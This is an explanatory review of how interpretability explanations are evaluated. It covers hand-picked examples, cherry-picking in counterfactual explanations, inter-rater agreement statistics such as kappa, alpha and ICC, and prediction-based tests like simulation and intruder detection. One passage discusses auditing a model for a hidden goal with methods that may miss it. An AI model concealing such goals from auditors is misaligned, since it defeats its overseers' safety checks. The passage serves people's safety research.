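Suppose one method gives an excellent explanation in 10% of cases and a useless one in the rest, while a second gives an adequate explanation in 80% of cases but never an excellent one. If each team tries 30 cases and prints its best three, the first team will have about three excellent explanations. Its paper will look better, and other researchers will probably build on its method. But the second method is much more useful to an engineer who wants to know why a particular system failed and can't swap that failure for one that is easier to explain. Selecting the best cases also favours methods that explain simple mechanisms,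 because people can grasp those quickly from a picture.

The first method has some merit, because a technique that works very well one time in ten shows what is possible, and later work may raise the rate. A hand-picked case can also show that something happens at least once. The argument against presenting only the best cases is strongest when authors don't report how often the method succeeded. If the first team had printed "3 of 30" beside its examples, other researchers could have decided which method to build on.

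The difference matters most when someone uses a method to check whether a model is safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that would reveal such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.075 / 0.975, or 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that if their present methods found no problem, this would probably be only very modest evidence that a model was safe, because there is a significant chance that the methods would have missed one.

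### A whole field's examples

In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) looked at how papers on machine learning in genomics report their explanations. They searched abstracts and found 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. A language model extracted the details from the full texts. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time.

In 86% of the papers, the authors used only one explanation method. In nearly half, they relied on visual inspection to judge whether the explanations were right, and in under 3% they tested them in a laboratory. Most papers reported one to three successful cases, typically without saying how many cases the authors had examined or whether any had failed.

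These percentages are probably less exact than they look. One search term, "attention mechanism", is also the name of a standard component of many models, so the search may have picked up papers that did not try to explain anything. But most of the papers that did try give too little information about failures to calculate a yield.

Zhou and colleagues therefore ran their own test, in which they trained three DNA models to predict where five transcription factors bind. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA, often at short patterns called motifs, and help switch genes on or off. The researchers then applied five explanation methods that score each position in a sequence by its importance. For more than 88,000 sequences, they took the motif's position from a database based on experiments and calculated how much of the motif overlapped with the highest-scoring stretch of the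 same length.

The results depended heavily on the protein. For CTCF, which binds a long, distinctive motif, the median overlap in one of the models was above 0.5 with every explanation method. For GATA1 and MAX, the median was between about 0.2 and 0.4, although the researchers had chosen MAX as an easy case. For SP1 and TBP, the great majority of overlaps were close to zero.

The dataset includes 1,808 SP1 sequences with a known motif, so even a method that located the motif in only 1% of them would leave 18 successes to choose from when picking figures for a paper. Zhou and colleagues print one success and one failure side by side and report that, for most of the proteins, such failures were far more common.

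An explanation that overlaps poorly with the motif can still be right about the model, because the motif's position is a fact about biology that the model may not use. SP1 binds in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, so a model might predict its binding from the proportion of those letters alone. An explanation that ignored the motif could then be faithful to the model. To test faithfulness, the researchers hid positions one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded how quickly the model's prediction changed. For SP1 and TBP, the prediction hardly changed, whichever method supplied the scores. Either all the methods missed the positions that mattered, or the prediction did not depend on any small set of positions.

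The explanation methods also disagreed with each other, with an average rank correlation below 0.4 for every pair. They agreed more on the 20 most important positions than Zhou and colleagues suggest. The most similar pair had an average overlap of 0.494, which for two lists of 20 means about 13 shared positions. The paper describes this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but the measure divides the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one, not by 20.

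### Rules for reporting examples

Zhou and colleagues propose reporting rules, some of which they want to make mandatory. Authors should apply at least three explanation methods of different kinds and report how well they agree. They should also compare the results with random scores, choose their numerical criteria before looking at any explanations, and report the spread of results across all test cases. They may still show individual examples, but they must say how they selected them and how representative the examples are.

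Laboratory tests are too expensive to run on everything, so under the rules, researchers should draw their targets at random from the whole range of scores, register them in advance and publish every result. Otherwise researchers tend to test only the predictions they are most confident in, and learn nothing about how often the others are wrong.

The rule about selecting examples addresses hand-picking most directly, and following it takes only a sentence or two. The rule about using three methods could backfire if authors don't follow the other rules, because it gives them three chances to find a good picture. Using three methods is an improvement only if the paper reports all of the results. Agreement between the methods is also limited evidence of faithfulness, because different methods can share a flaw.

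### Why a reader can't detect hand-picking afterwards

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied whether an outsider could check what researchers say about how they chose their examples. They worked on counterfactual explanations, which describe how a person's details would have to differ for a model to reach a different decision.

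In a fictional example, a model rejects Alice's loan application. Bob, who has to explain the decision, finds that the model would have accepted her if she had earned more and worked for two more years. It would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Bob has said that he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible, but he gives Alice the first explanation so that she won't learn about the second.

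To define what Bob did wrong, Hinns and colleagues start from a set of models F, a set of explanation methods 𝒜 and a utility function u that scores each explanation. For a person x, the admissible explanations are everything that those methods produce from those models:

E(x) = {A_f(x) : f ∈ F, A ∈ 𝒜}.

The scores rank these explanations, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if it does not rank first (rank(e) > 1).

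This definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of hand-picking. If authors say they will show the highest-scoring unit and then show it, the definition doesn't count that as cherry-picking, even though the unit may be nothing like the others. The definition also can't be applied to a figure whose authors never stated a ranking, such as the one about unit 2,417.

The definition relies on the utility function that the provider really used, but an outsider sees only the one that the provider announces. In another of the paper's examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. Two of the changes that would have got her the loan are:

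| Change | Features changed | Distance from her real details |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, and aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The first explanation is better if the lender counts features, and the second is better if the lender measures distance after putting the features on a common scale. Both criteria are standard. A lender that wants to hide the role of gender can look at both explanations, choose the second and then say that it ranks by distance. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance.

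What an auditor can establish depends on how much the provider shares:

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The stated models, methods, utility function, code and random seeds | Whether the stated procedure gives the reported explanation |
| Only some of these, for example no seeds or no model | Whether the explanation is consistent with a guess at the missing parts |
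| Only the explanations | Very little, unless they contradict a claim about the model |

A lender would contradict itself, for example, if it claimed to use a simple linear model but gave explanations that no linear model could produce.

Hinns and colleagues tested the first kind of access on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. They ran a program called DiCE with ten random seeds to get ten candidate explanations for each person. Their simulated provider secretly avoided every candidate that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider claimed to rank candidates by distance, an auditor who reran the procedure on ten people could see that some reported explanations were not the closest available.

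When the provider claimed to rank by the number of features changed, checking the same ten people did not reveal the deception, because many explanations tied. For eight of the first 100 people, the reported explanation was worse than the best available. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten people at random would miss the deception 43% of the time, and would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of catching it.

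An auditor's task is much harder without the random seeds. In another experiment, the researchers varied the seeds of the model and of DiCE and compared runs in which DiCE could change any feature with runs in which it could not change sensitive ones. Each run covered 500 people. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by that measure. This can happen because DiCE tries random changes and stops at the first that works, and having fewer features to choose from can steer it away from changes that achieve nothing. An auditor who expects cherry-picked explanations to be of lower quality would not detect the cherry-picking in those pairs.

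The restricted runs only approximate cherry-picking, because they limit the search instead of choosing among finished explanations. The experiments also use one dataset and mostly one program. But the main reason detection fails does not depend on these limitations. An auditor who reruns the code can confirm that the procedure produces the reported explanation, but cannot learn how many other seeds, settings or methods the provider tried first. Finding one better explanation is enough to expose cherry-picking, but the auditor would have to check every admissible explanation to rule it out.

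Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting providers' choices in advance. Providers would either commit to a set of seeds before running anything or report results averaged over many seeds. Each industry would agree on which utility functions and methods to use. Researchers writing a paper about units could similarly state, before labelling anything, that the figure will show twenty units drawn from layer six with a particular seed.

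Readers of such a paper may be better placed than Hinns's auditor. A layer or an SAE has a fixed, numbered list of units, so when the authors release the model and the SAE, anyone can draw their own sample from the list and compare the result with the published figure. Outsiders cannot do this for a private model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and have to rely on the yield the company reports.

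## How far people agree when they rate explanations

Anthropic's estimate that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for a quarter of prompts depends on what Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying. Other people might have chosen a different quarter, or a smaller share. Researchers can find out with a rating study, in which people rate many explanations again.

Whoever designs such a study has to choose the material, the question, the scale and the raters. For unit 2,417, raters could see the three sentences and the label, and answer "How well does this label describe what the unit responds to?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (perfectly). They could be interpretability researchers or people recruited online. Each choice can change the result. Raters would probably give "bad weather" a 5 if they saw only the three sentences, but probably not if they also saw how the unit responds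 to the sentence about the strike.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of explanations on which two raters agree, but it is misleading when most explanations get the same verdict. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 explanations good, and they agree on 84:

| | B says good | B says bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says good** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **A says bad** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
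| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If both had ignored the explanations and said "good" at random 90% of the time, they would have agreed on about 82 anyway (81 good and 1 bad). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa is low here because the raters hardly agree on which explanations are bad. B rejects two of the ten explanations that A rejects, and chance alone would give one. If each rater had called 50 explanations good and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68.

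Two careful raters can get a low kappa just because most of the explanations are good. A sample with so few bad explanations also contains little information about whether the raters can recognise one. The 95% interval around the kappa of 0.11 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.5, so the result is consistent with both useless and moderately reliable raters.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. For ratings on a five-point scale, researchers often use weighted kappa instead, which penalises larger disagreements more. With quadratic weights, a difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one.

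Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with several kinds of scale. It is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same explanation and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole study. Because alpha pools everyone's ratings, it falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another. Researchers usually treat values below 0.667 as too low even for tentative conclusions.

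Van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC) for automated scores, but researchers can also calculate it for human ratings. Differences between raters then lower the ICC, as noise does. Researchers can also use it to estimate how much more reliable an average over many raters is than one person's rating.

### Two studies with opposite results

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of a chatbot's answers to questions about the parts of a network, such as "What does dimension 63 encode?" The system looks up stored statistics about each part, which the paper calls Manifestation Units, and a language model turns them into an answer. Nine people with different levels of expertise made 315 evaluations of answers about a network that generates faces. They scored seven qualities, including correctness,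 usefulness and trustworthiness, from 1 to 5.

The average score was good, at 4.01, but average alpha was only 0.021. For a second set of 297 evaluations, of answers about an image classifier, alpha was −0.009.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, got a very different result. They built an agent that describes what activates an SAE feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and promote words like "cute" and "lovely". Two researchers with experience of SAEs independently rated the descriptions of 40 features. Their weighted kappa was 0.841 for the plausibility of the connection.

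| | Chouman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A chatbot's answers about a network's parts | Descriptions of 40 SAE features |
| Raters | Nine, from beginners to experts | Two experienced researchers |
| Question | Seven general qualities | Whether a stated connection is plausible |
| Ratings within one point | 78% | 93% |
| Agreement beyond chance | alpha 0.021 | weighted kappa 0.841 |

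The two researchers in the second study agreed less when they labeled the kind of connection each feature showed. They could choose "equivalent" if the input and output expressed the same idea, "shift" if they expressed different but related ideas, or "break" if there was no coherent link. They chose the same label for 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.576. With only 40 features, the true kappa could plausibly lie between about 0.4 and 0.8.

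### What the low values mean

Chouman and colleagues attribute their alpha to differences in expertise rather than to unreliable ratings, because experts gave lower scores than beginners throughout. On this reading, the raters agreed about which answers were better and differed only in how strict they were. As support, they note that 78.4% of rating pairs were within one point of each other, and they conclude that practical agreement was strong.

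That percentage is less impressive when most scores are high. Suppose raters ignored the answers and scored at random, with a 35% chance of giving a 5, 40% a 4, 18% a 3, 5% a 2 and 2% a 1. Their average score would be 4.01, as in the real study. Two such raters would give identical scores 32% of the time and be within one point of each other 76% of the time. The real raters gave identical scores 32.1% of the time and did little better than the random raters on either measure.

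Differences in strictness also explain only a small part of the disagreement. In the first set of evaluations, 46.3% of pairs of ratings differed by one point and 21.6% by two or more, so the average squared difference was at least 0.463 × 1 + 0.216 × 4 = 1.33. Beginners' scores were 0.41 points higher than experts' on average. When a beginner is paired with an expert, this gap contributes 0.41², or 0.17, to the average squared difference, which is about an eighth of the total. For the image classifier, the gap was 0.65 points and the same calculation gives about 30%. Pairs of raters with similar expertise disagreed for other reasons.

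As further evidence, the paper reports how consistently the evaluators ranked the seven qualities, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). W was 0.260 for the first set and 0.083 for the second, while nine people ranking at random would average about 0.11. Even a high W would not show that the evaluators agreed on which answers were good, because they could agree that the answers were more coherent than useful and still disagree about individual answers.

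The ICC for a single rater was 0.066, so differences between the answers accounted for less than 7% of the variation in scores. Averaging the scores of all nine raters raised the ICC to 0.377. Reaching 0.8 would take about 57 raters of the same kind.

### Why one pair of raters agreed so much more

Part of the contrast is probably due to how much the explanations vary in quality. If they are all about equally good, even careful raters will get a low alpha or ICC, because there are no real differences to agree on. Suppose raters' individual quirks add a variance of 0.5 to each rating. If the quality of the explanations has a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. If that variance is only 0.05, the same raters get an ICC of about 0.09.

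Liu and colleagues sensibly chose 40 features with low, middle and high scores, since they wanted to know whether people could recognise both good and bad descriptions, but this choice also raised kappa. A random sample would have contained fewer bad descriptions, because 80% of the 250 features in their main experiment passed all the automatic tests. When their ratings were reduced to pass or fail, the researchers agreed on 92.5% of the features, which gives a kappa of 0.826. With the same rate of agreement, kappa would have been only 0.58 if each researcher had passed 90% of the features.

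The chatbot's answers may have been more alike, since they came from fixed templates and stored statistics, and over 94% passed automatic checks for factual accuracy. But a low ICC can result either from answers of similar quality or from raters having different ideas of what makes an answer good. The researchers could have distinguished these causes by adding some deliberately bad answers. If the raters had still disagreed, uniform quality would not have been the reason.

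Expertise could also affect agreement, since two people who work on SAEs have probably learned to judge explanations in similar ways. However, scores in the Chouman study varied more among experts than among beginners, which suggests that expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. The paper does not report alpha for each level of expertise, and the two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of expertise.

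The evidence is better on how the wording of the question affects agreement, because Liu's two researchers both answered two questions about the same features. Their kappa was 0.826 for whether a connection was plausible enough to pass and 0.576 for what kind of connection it was. Neither kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so weighting doesn't explain the difference.

For the relation labels, agreement of 70% with a kappa of 0.576 implies that chance agreement was about 29%. If two people use three labels at the same rates as each other, they should agree by chance at least a third of the time. The researchers therefore used the labels at different rates, perhaps because one was quicker to call a connection a "shift". A clearer boundary between the labels might have improved agreement.

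### Why raters can agree and be wrong

Agreement shows that raters judged explanations in a similar way. They may have responded to accuracy, or they may share a preference for simple or familiar explanations. If two people both mark down any label that mentions two unrelated things, their kappa could be close to 1 even though some of those labels are correct.

Bolukbasi's annotators differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns. A rating study would detect a difference like that, but not a tendency that all the raters share. Liu and colleagues claim only that the two researchers agreed about plausibility, not that they established what the features do.

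A stronger test compares people's reactions with a known right answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 participants recruited online. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. An AI system called Marvin suggested answers. Some participants saw only Marvin's suggestion and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

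The researchers chose the questions so that Marvin was about as accurate as the participants. Marvin was right on 84% of the reviews, and participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, so always following its advice would not earn them the bonus. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw Marvin's suggestion and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. The difference between those last two scores was not significant.

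That similar total combined two opposite effects. Highlighting the words that supported Marvin's suggestion made participants more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The LSAT questions showed the same pattern, but with the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when Marvin was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that Marvin's mistakes were easier to spot in the reviews, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

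In one condition, a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand. Among people judging beer reviews, 53% found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for similar explanations generated automatically, but people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a clearer conflict between what people trusted and what helped them. In the main experiment, 102 participants looked at 24 pictures of meals and decided whether each meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat. Eighteen people worked alone, 19 saw an AI's recommendation, and 65 also saw explanations. The AI was simulated and was right 75% of the time.

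For half of the meals, an explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised, and for the other half it showed four supposedly similar meals. People trusted the AI more with explanations (3.56 on a five-point scale) than without (3.17), although the explanations did not describe any real model's reasoning.

| | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
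| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

When asked to choose, 65% of participants said they had more trust in the AI that showed ingredient lists. A rating study would have favoured these lists, even though people using them were much worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. When the AI was right, accuracy did not differ significantly.

In this experiment, participants who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendation. Always accepting the recommendation would have scored 75%. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with a nearly identical set-up and got the same main results. The preference for ingredient lists depended on the task. A separate group that had to predict the AI's decisions trusted it more when it showed similar meals.

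In both studies, the right answer was about the review, the question or the meal. Neither study measured whether an explanation faithfully described a network, and most participants were not experts. The studies still show that people can find an explanation convincing for reasons unrelated to whether the conclusion it supports is correct.

### When other laboratories repeat the ratings

High agreement within one group also doesn't guarantee that another group would give similar ratings. More evidence about this comes from language processing, where researchers often ask people to compare texts written by different systems. CiTIUS's *ReproHum* describes a plan for more than 50 coordinated attempts to repeat such evaluations in different laboratories.

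The organisers struggled to find suitable studies because many evaluations lacked the details another team would need to repeat them. Some had more basic faults, such as buggy code, flawed rating forms or improperly excluded raters. The published repeats therefore cover only studies whose materials were good enough to use.

Repeat studies have had mixed results. The one closest to rating explanations is *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024). For each of 40 inputs, raters ranked three explanations of a fact-checking verdict, one a reference and two written by models, by how well they covered the important points. The scores differed slightly from those in the original study, but the main conclusions held. *ReproHum*, by Arvan and Parde, repeated a study of whether paraphrases kept the meaning of a sentence. Its results agreed strongly with the original results and confirmed the ranking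 of the systems.

Two laboratories repeated an evaluation of DExperts, a method for steering a language model's output, for example away from toxic language. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce the original judgements of fluency. They had limited information about the original study, no access to its participant pool and no record of individual responses. In *ReproHum #0927-3*, the other repeat, raters gave DExperts better scores for both fluency and toxicity than in the original study, but they also gave the competing methods higher scores.

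These results suggest that a new group of raters is more likely to reproduce the ranking of systems than their exact scores. If the new raters are more generous to every system, the average scores will rise but the ranking may not change. A paper that reports an average rating of 4.01 out of 5 should therefore also report the same raters' scores for a comparison, such as an older method or a deliberately poor explanation.

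The repeats continue in a series of shared tasks, in which several laboratories follow a common plan. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth, which was the first to add evaluations by language models as a "sanity check" on the human ones. These added evaluations may help to identify a strange result, but they could also reflect the preferences of the people whose writing the models were trained on.

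### Rubrics and blinding

A rubric states what each score means, so raters don't have to invent their own standards. Bansal and colleagues used something similar to sort participants' comments about how they had used Marvin. Two annotators read some of the comments together, settled on a set of categories, and then applied them separately. They agreed 93% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.71, but these figures are based on only the 2 of 30 comments per condition that went to both annotators.

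A rubric can still be confusing. Liu and colleagues had a language model score their descriptions using a rubric that gives 1 when there is no supported relation between a feature's input and output, and 2 when the evidence contradicts the proposed relation. Many raters would consider a contradicted claim worse than an unsupported one and might reverse these scores. A rubric can also make raters agree on the wrong score. If it gives full marks whenever all the top-activating examples share a theme, raters will agree that "bad weather" deserves full marks.

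Blinding hides information that could bias a rater, such as which method produced an explanation. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an influential early study of SAE features, combined blinding with a rubric. A team member scored features and neurons from a small language model without being told which were which. The rubric allowed up to 14 points, partly for how confident the rater was in an explanation and how well it fitted the examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

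Such a large difference is hard to attribute to chance, and blinding made it harder for the rater to favour the new method deliberately. But with only one rater, nobody could calculate a kappa. Blinding may also have been incomplete, because an experienced rater could often guess that an especially tidy set of examples came from a feature. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used several blinded raters to compare new designs of SAE with older ones. They found the features about equally interpretable, which supported the claim that the new designs had technical advantages without making features harder to interpret.

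Liu's two researchers did not see each other's ratings or the language model's scores. Their ratings were mainly meant to check that model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which then scored far more features than people could. When both scores and ratings were reduced to pass or fail, the model's scores matched one researcher's ratings on 38 of the 40 features and the other's on 37.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written the descriptions it scored, so its scores might have been biased in their favour. Liu and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, score the 250 features from the main experiment without access to the first model's verdicts. The two models agreed on whether a connection passed in 80.4% of cases, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.649. The rank correlation between the two researchers' scores was 0.865, though on a smaller sample chosen for its wide range of quality.

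## Testing an explanation by what it lets people or models predict

A researcher can test the label "bad weather" for unit 2,417 by asking a rater to predict which of two new sentences will activate the unit more strongly, then running the network on both. The prediction can be proved wrong, whereas a rating of five out of five for the label is only an opinion. Guessing would be right half the time, so a good explanation should raise accuracy well above 50%.

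### People predicting activations

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people this kind of question about units in Inception V1, an image classifier. The units were channels, detectors that the network applies at every position in an image. They were testing feature visualisations, then a popular way to show what a unit responds to. To make one, a program starts with an image, typically of random noise, and keeps changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation.

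In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. Ten people did this with synthetic images as examples, with ordinary photographs as examples, and with no examples. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without examples, they were close to chance.

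A second experiment with 23 people repeated the comparison. Accuracy with photographs was almost the same as in the first experiment, at 91%, but accuracy with synthetic images was only 72%. The ranking of the two methods was therefore more reproducible than the score for synthetic images. People familiar with this kind of network did no better than people who weren't.

The first experiment also tested whether hand-picked channels are easier to understand than randomly chosen ones. The hand-picked channels were ones that the developers of the visualisation method had published as particularly interpretable. Participants were slightly more accurate on them, but the difference was not significant for either photographs (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18). Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor concern.

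This is some evidence against the worry about hand-picking, but the test was weak. It had ten participants, and their accuracy with photographs was already so high that hand-picked channels could do little better. The hand-picked channels all came from one branch of the network, and the researchers had to pick some themselves because the published set had none for two layers. The two photographs in each trial also came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, and hand-picked channels might differ more from typical ones on images that activate them moderately.

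The synthetic images clearly improved participants' predictions, but their ratings of how intuitive the images were varied greatly and were neutral on average. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much the images helped. The researchers were also often surprised that participants had found the right answer. Buçinca's experiment found a mismatch in the other direction, with people preferring explanations that made them worse at noticing an AI's mistakes.

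### Predicting which part of an image matters

Someone can recognise the kind of image that activates a unit without knowing which part of the image the unit responds to. For example, dogs' eyes usually appear on dogs' faces, so photographs of dogs don't show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. Supporters of feature visualisation claimed that synthetic images could show which it was.

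Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a square patch. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

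The study recruited 323 people online, and each saw only one type of example:

| Examples shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |

Participants without any examples scored 60%, which is better than chance, perhaps because they assumed that a patch over the main object would matter most. Those shown synthetic images scored 67% or 68% (the paper gives both figures), which closed only about a fifth of the gap between 60% and a perfect score. The blurred photographs were sharp only at the patch that mattered most to the unit, which pointed participants to the right kind of detail, but they didn't help more than the other displays. Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that synthetic images gave people a better causal understanding than simpler displays.

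These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since both used a single network from the mid-2010s and explained its units with pictures instead of words. In 2023 Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel published a larger study whose main conclusion is its title, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. As Oikarinen and colleagues describe it, raters saw the inputs that activated a neuron most and least, then predicted whether another input would activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) have since run three large studies with people to compare neurons with features from SAEs and similar methods, because direct comparisons were still rare. For language models, however, researchers now mostly ask another language model to make the predictions.

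### How a language model scores a label

Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with a method called simulation. Given only the label, a language model predicts the unit's activation at each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose unit 2,417 responds to whatever stops people from travelling, and the text is "Storm and strike closed ports". The table shows invented activations and the predictions a model might make from two labels.

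| | Storm | and | strike | closed | ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "bad weather" | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted from "things that stop travel" | 9 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

If aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²).

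The real activations average 3 and the predictions from "bad weather" average 2. The score for "bad weather" is 42 / √(68 × 62), or 0.65, and the score for "things that stop travel" is 68 / √(68 × 70), or 0.99. If the text had contained "snow" instead of "strike", both labels would have led to similar predictions and similar scores. The result therefore depends on whether the test includes text for which the labels lead to different predictions.

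Correlation also ignores the overall size of the predictions. A model that predicted exactly half of every real activation would get a perfect score.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, because the model must predict a number for every token, and it works well only with fairly powerful models. Paulo and colleagues (2024) therefore used two simpler tests. In detection, the model reads an excerpt and predicts whether the unit is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, one token in the excerpt is highlighted, and the model predicts whether the unit is active on that token.

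These tests can give different results for the same label. In a detection test on "Storm and strike closed ports", a model using the label "bad weather" would correctly predict from the word "storm" that the unit is active, so the test would not reveal that the label is wrong about "strike". A fuzzing test would reveal this if it highlighted "strike".

### Intruder detection

A low score on any of these tests is hard to interpret because the unit may have no clear pattern, the label may describe a clear pattern badly, or the model making the predictions may not be good enough. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids the problem of bad labels by removing the label. It also questions the assumption that a unit is interpretable only if a few words can state its meaning.

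In their test, intruder detection, a person or model reads five short excerpts and has to find the intruder. The other four activate the same SAE feature to a similar degree, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Some tokens are highlighted in each excerpt. These are the tokens on which the feature is active in the four excerpts, and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

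Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and did the test themselves on 56 features. Their average accuracy was 65% overall and 78% for excerpts from the top tenth of each feature's activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for about one in seven.

They then gave the same task to language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although people generally found the features easier than the model did. In a comparison of 40 features, the correlation between two people was 0.87, and Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69.

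The correlation of 0.87 is encouraging, but each feature in that comparison had only three to five prompts, so one lucky guess could change its score a lot. If both people saw the same prompts, part of the correlation may come from some prompts being easier than others. The human raters had also designed the test, so other people might agree less.

A variation of the test checks whether a feature means the same thing at every level of activation. All five excerpts activate the feature, but one does so much more or less strongly than the rest. If the feature were an on-off switch for a single concept, the odd excerpt would be impossible to identify. With four excerpts from the top tenth of activations and one from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one 51% of the time. With four from the bottom tenth and one from the top, it did so only about 13% of the time, below the 20%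 expected from guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features are not on-off switches for a single concept.

They also tried a test that takes much less compute and doesn't need a large language model. It uses a small model that represents whole texts as points in space, and measures whether excerpts that activate a feature are closer to each other than to other excerpts. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intruder scores. This may be because the small model's representation of a text depends too little on the particular token that activates the feature.

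Intruder detection shows whether people can recognise a pattern in a feature, but not whether they have recognised the right one. Suppose four excerpts describe ferries and flights that storms cancelled, and the fifth describes a football match. Someone who thinks the feature responds to bad weather will choose the football match as the intruder, and so will someone who thinks it responds to failed journeys.

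### Checking whether a score notices a bad label

A scoring method is useful only if it gives bad labels lower scores than good ones. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks that take a correct label for a unit, make it worse, and test whether the score falls. Both start with a list of the inputs the label fits. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of those inputs, as if the label were too narrow. The extra-labels test keeps them all and adds an equal number of wrong inputs, as if the label were too broad.

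Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 1,000 sentences, and a perfect label fits exactly those 10:

| Score | Perfect label | 5 correct sentences removed | 10 wrong sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Recall is unaffected by sentences the label wrongly includes, and precision is unaffected by sentences it misses. Accuracy hardly changes in either case, because the label is still right about the hundreds of sentences on which the unit is inactive. The problem is worse for units that are active less often, which SAE training is designed to produce.

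Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on 18 scoring metrics, using simulated units and real ones from image and language models. For a metric to pass a check, its score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of units. Only five metrics passed all the checks: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, IoU and AUPRC.

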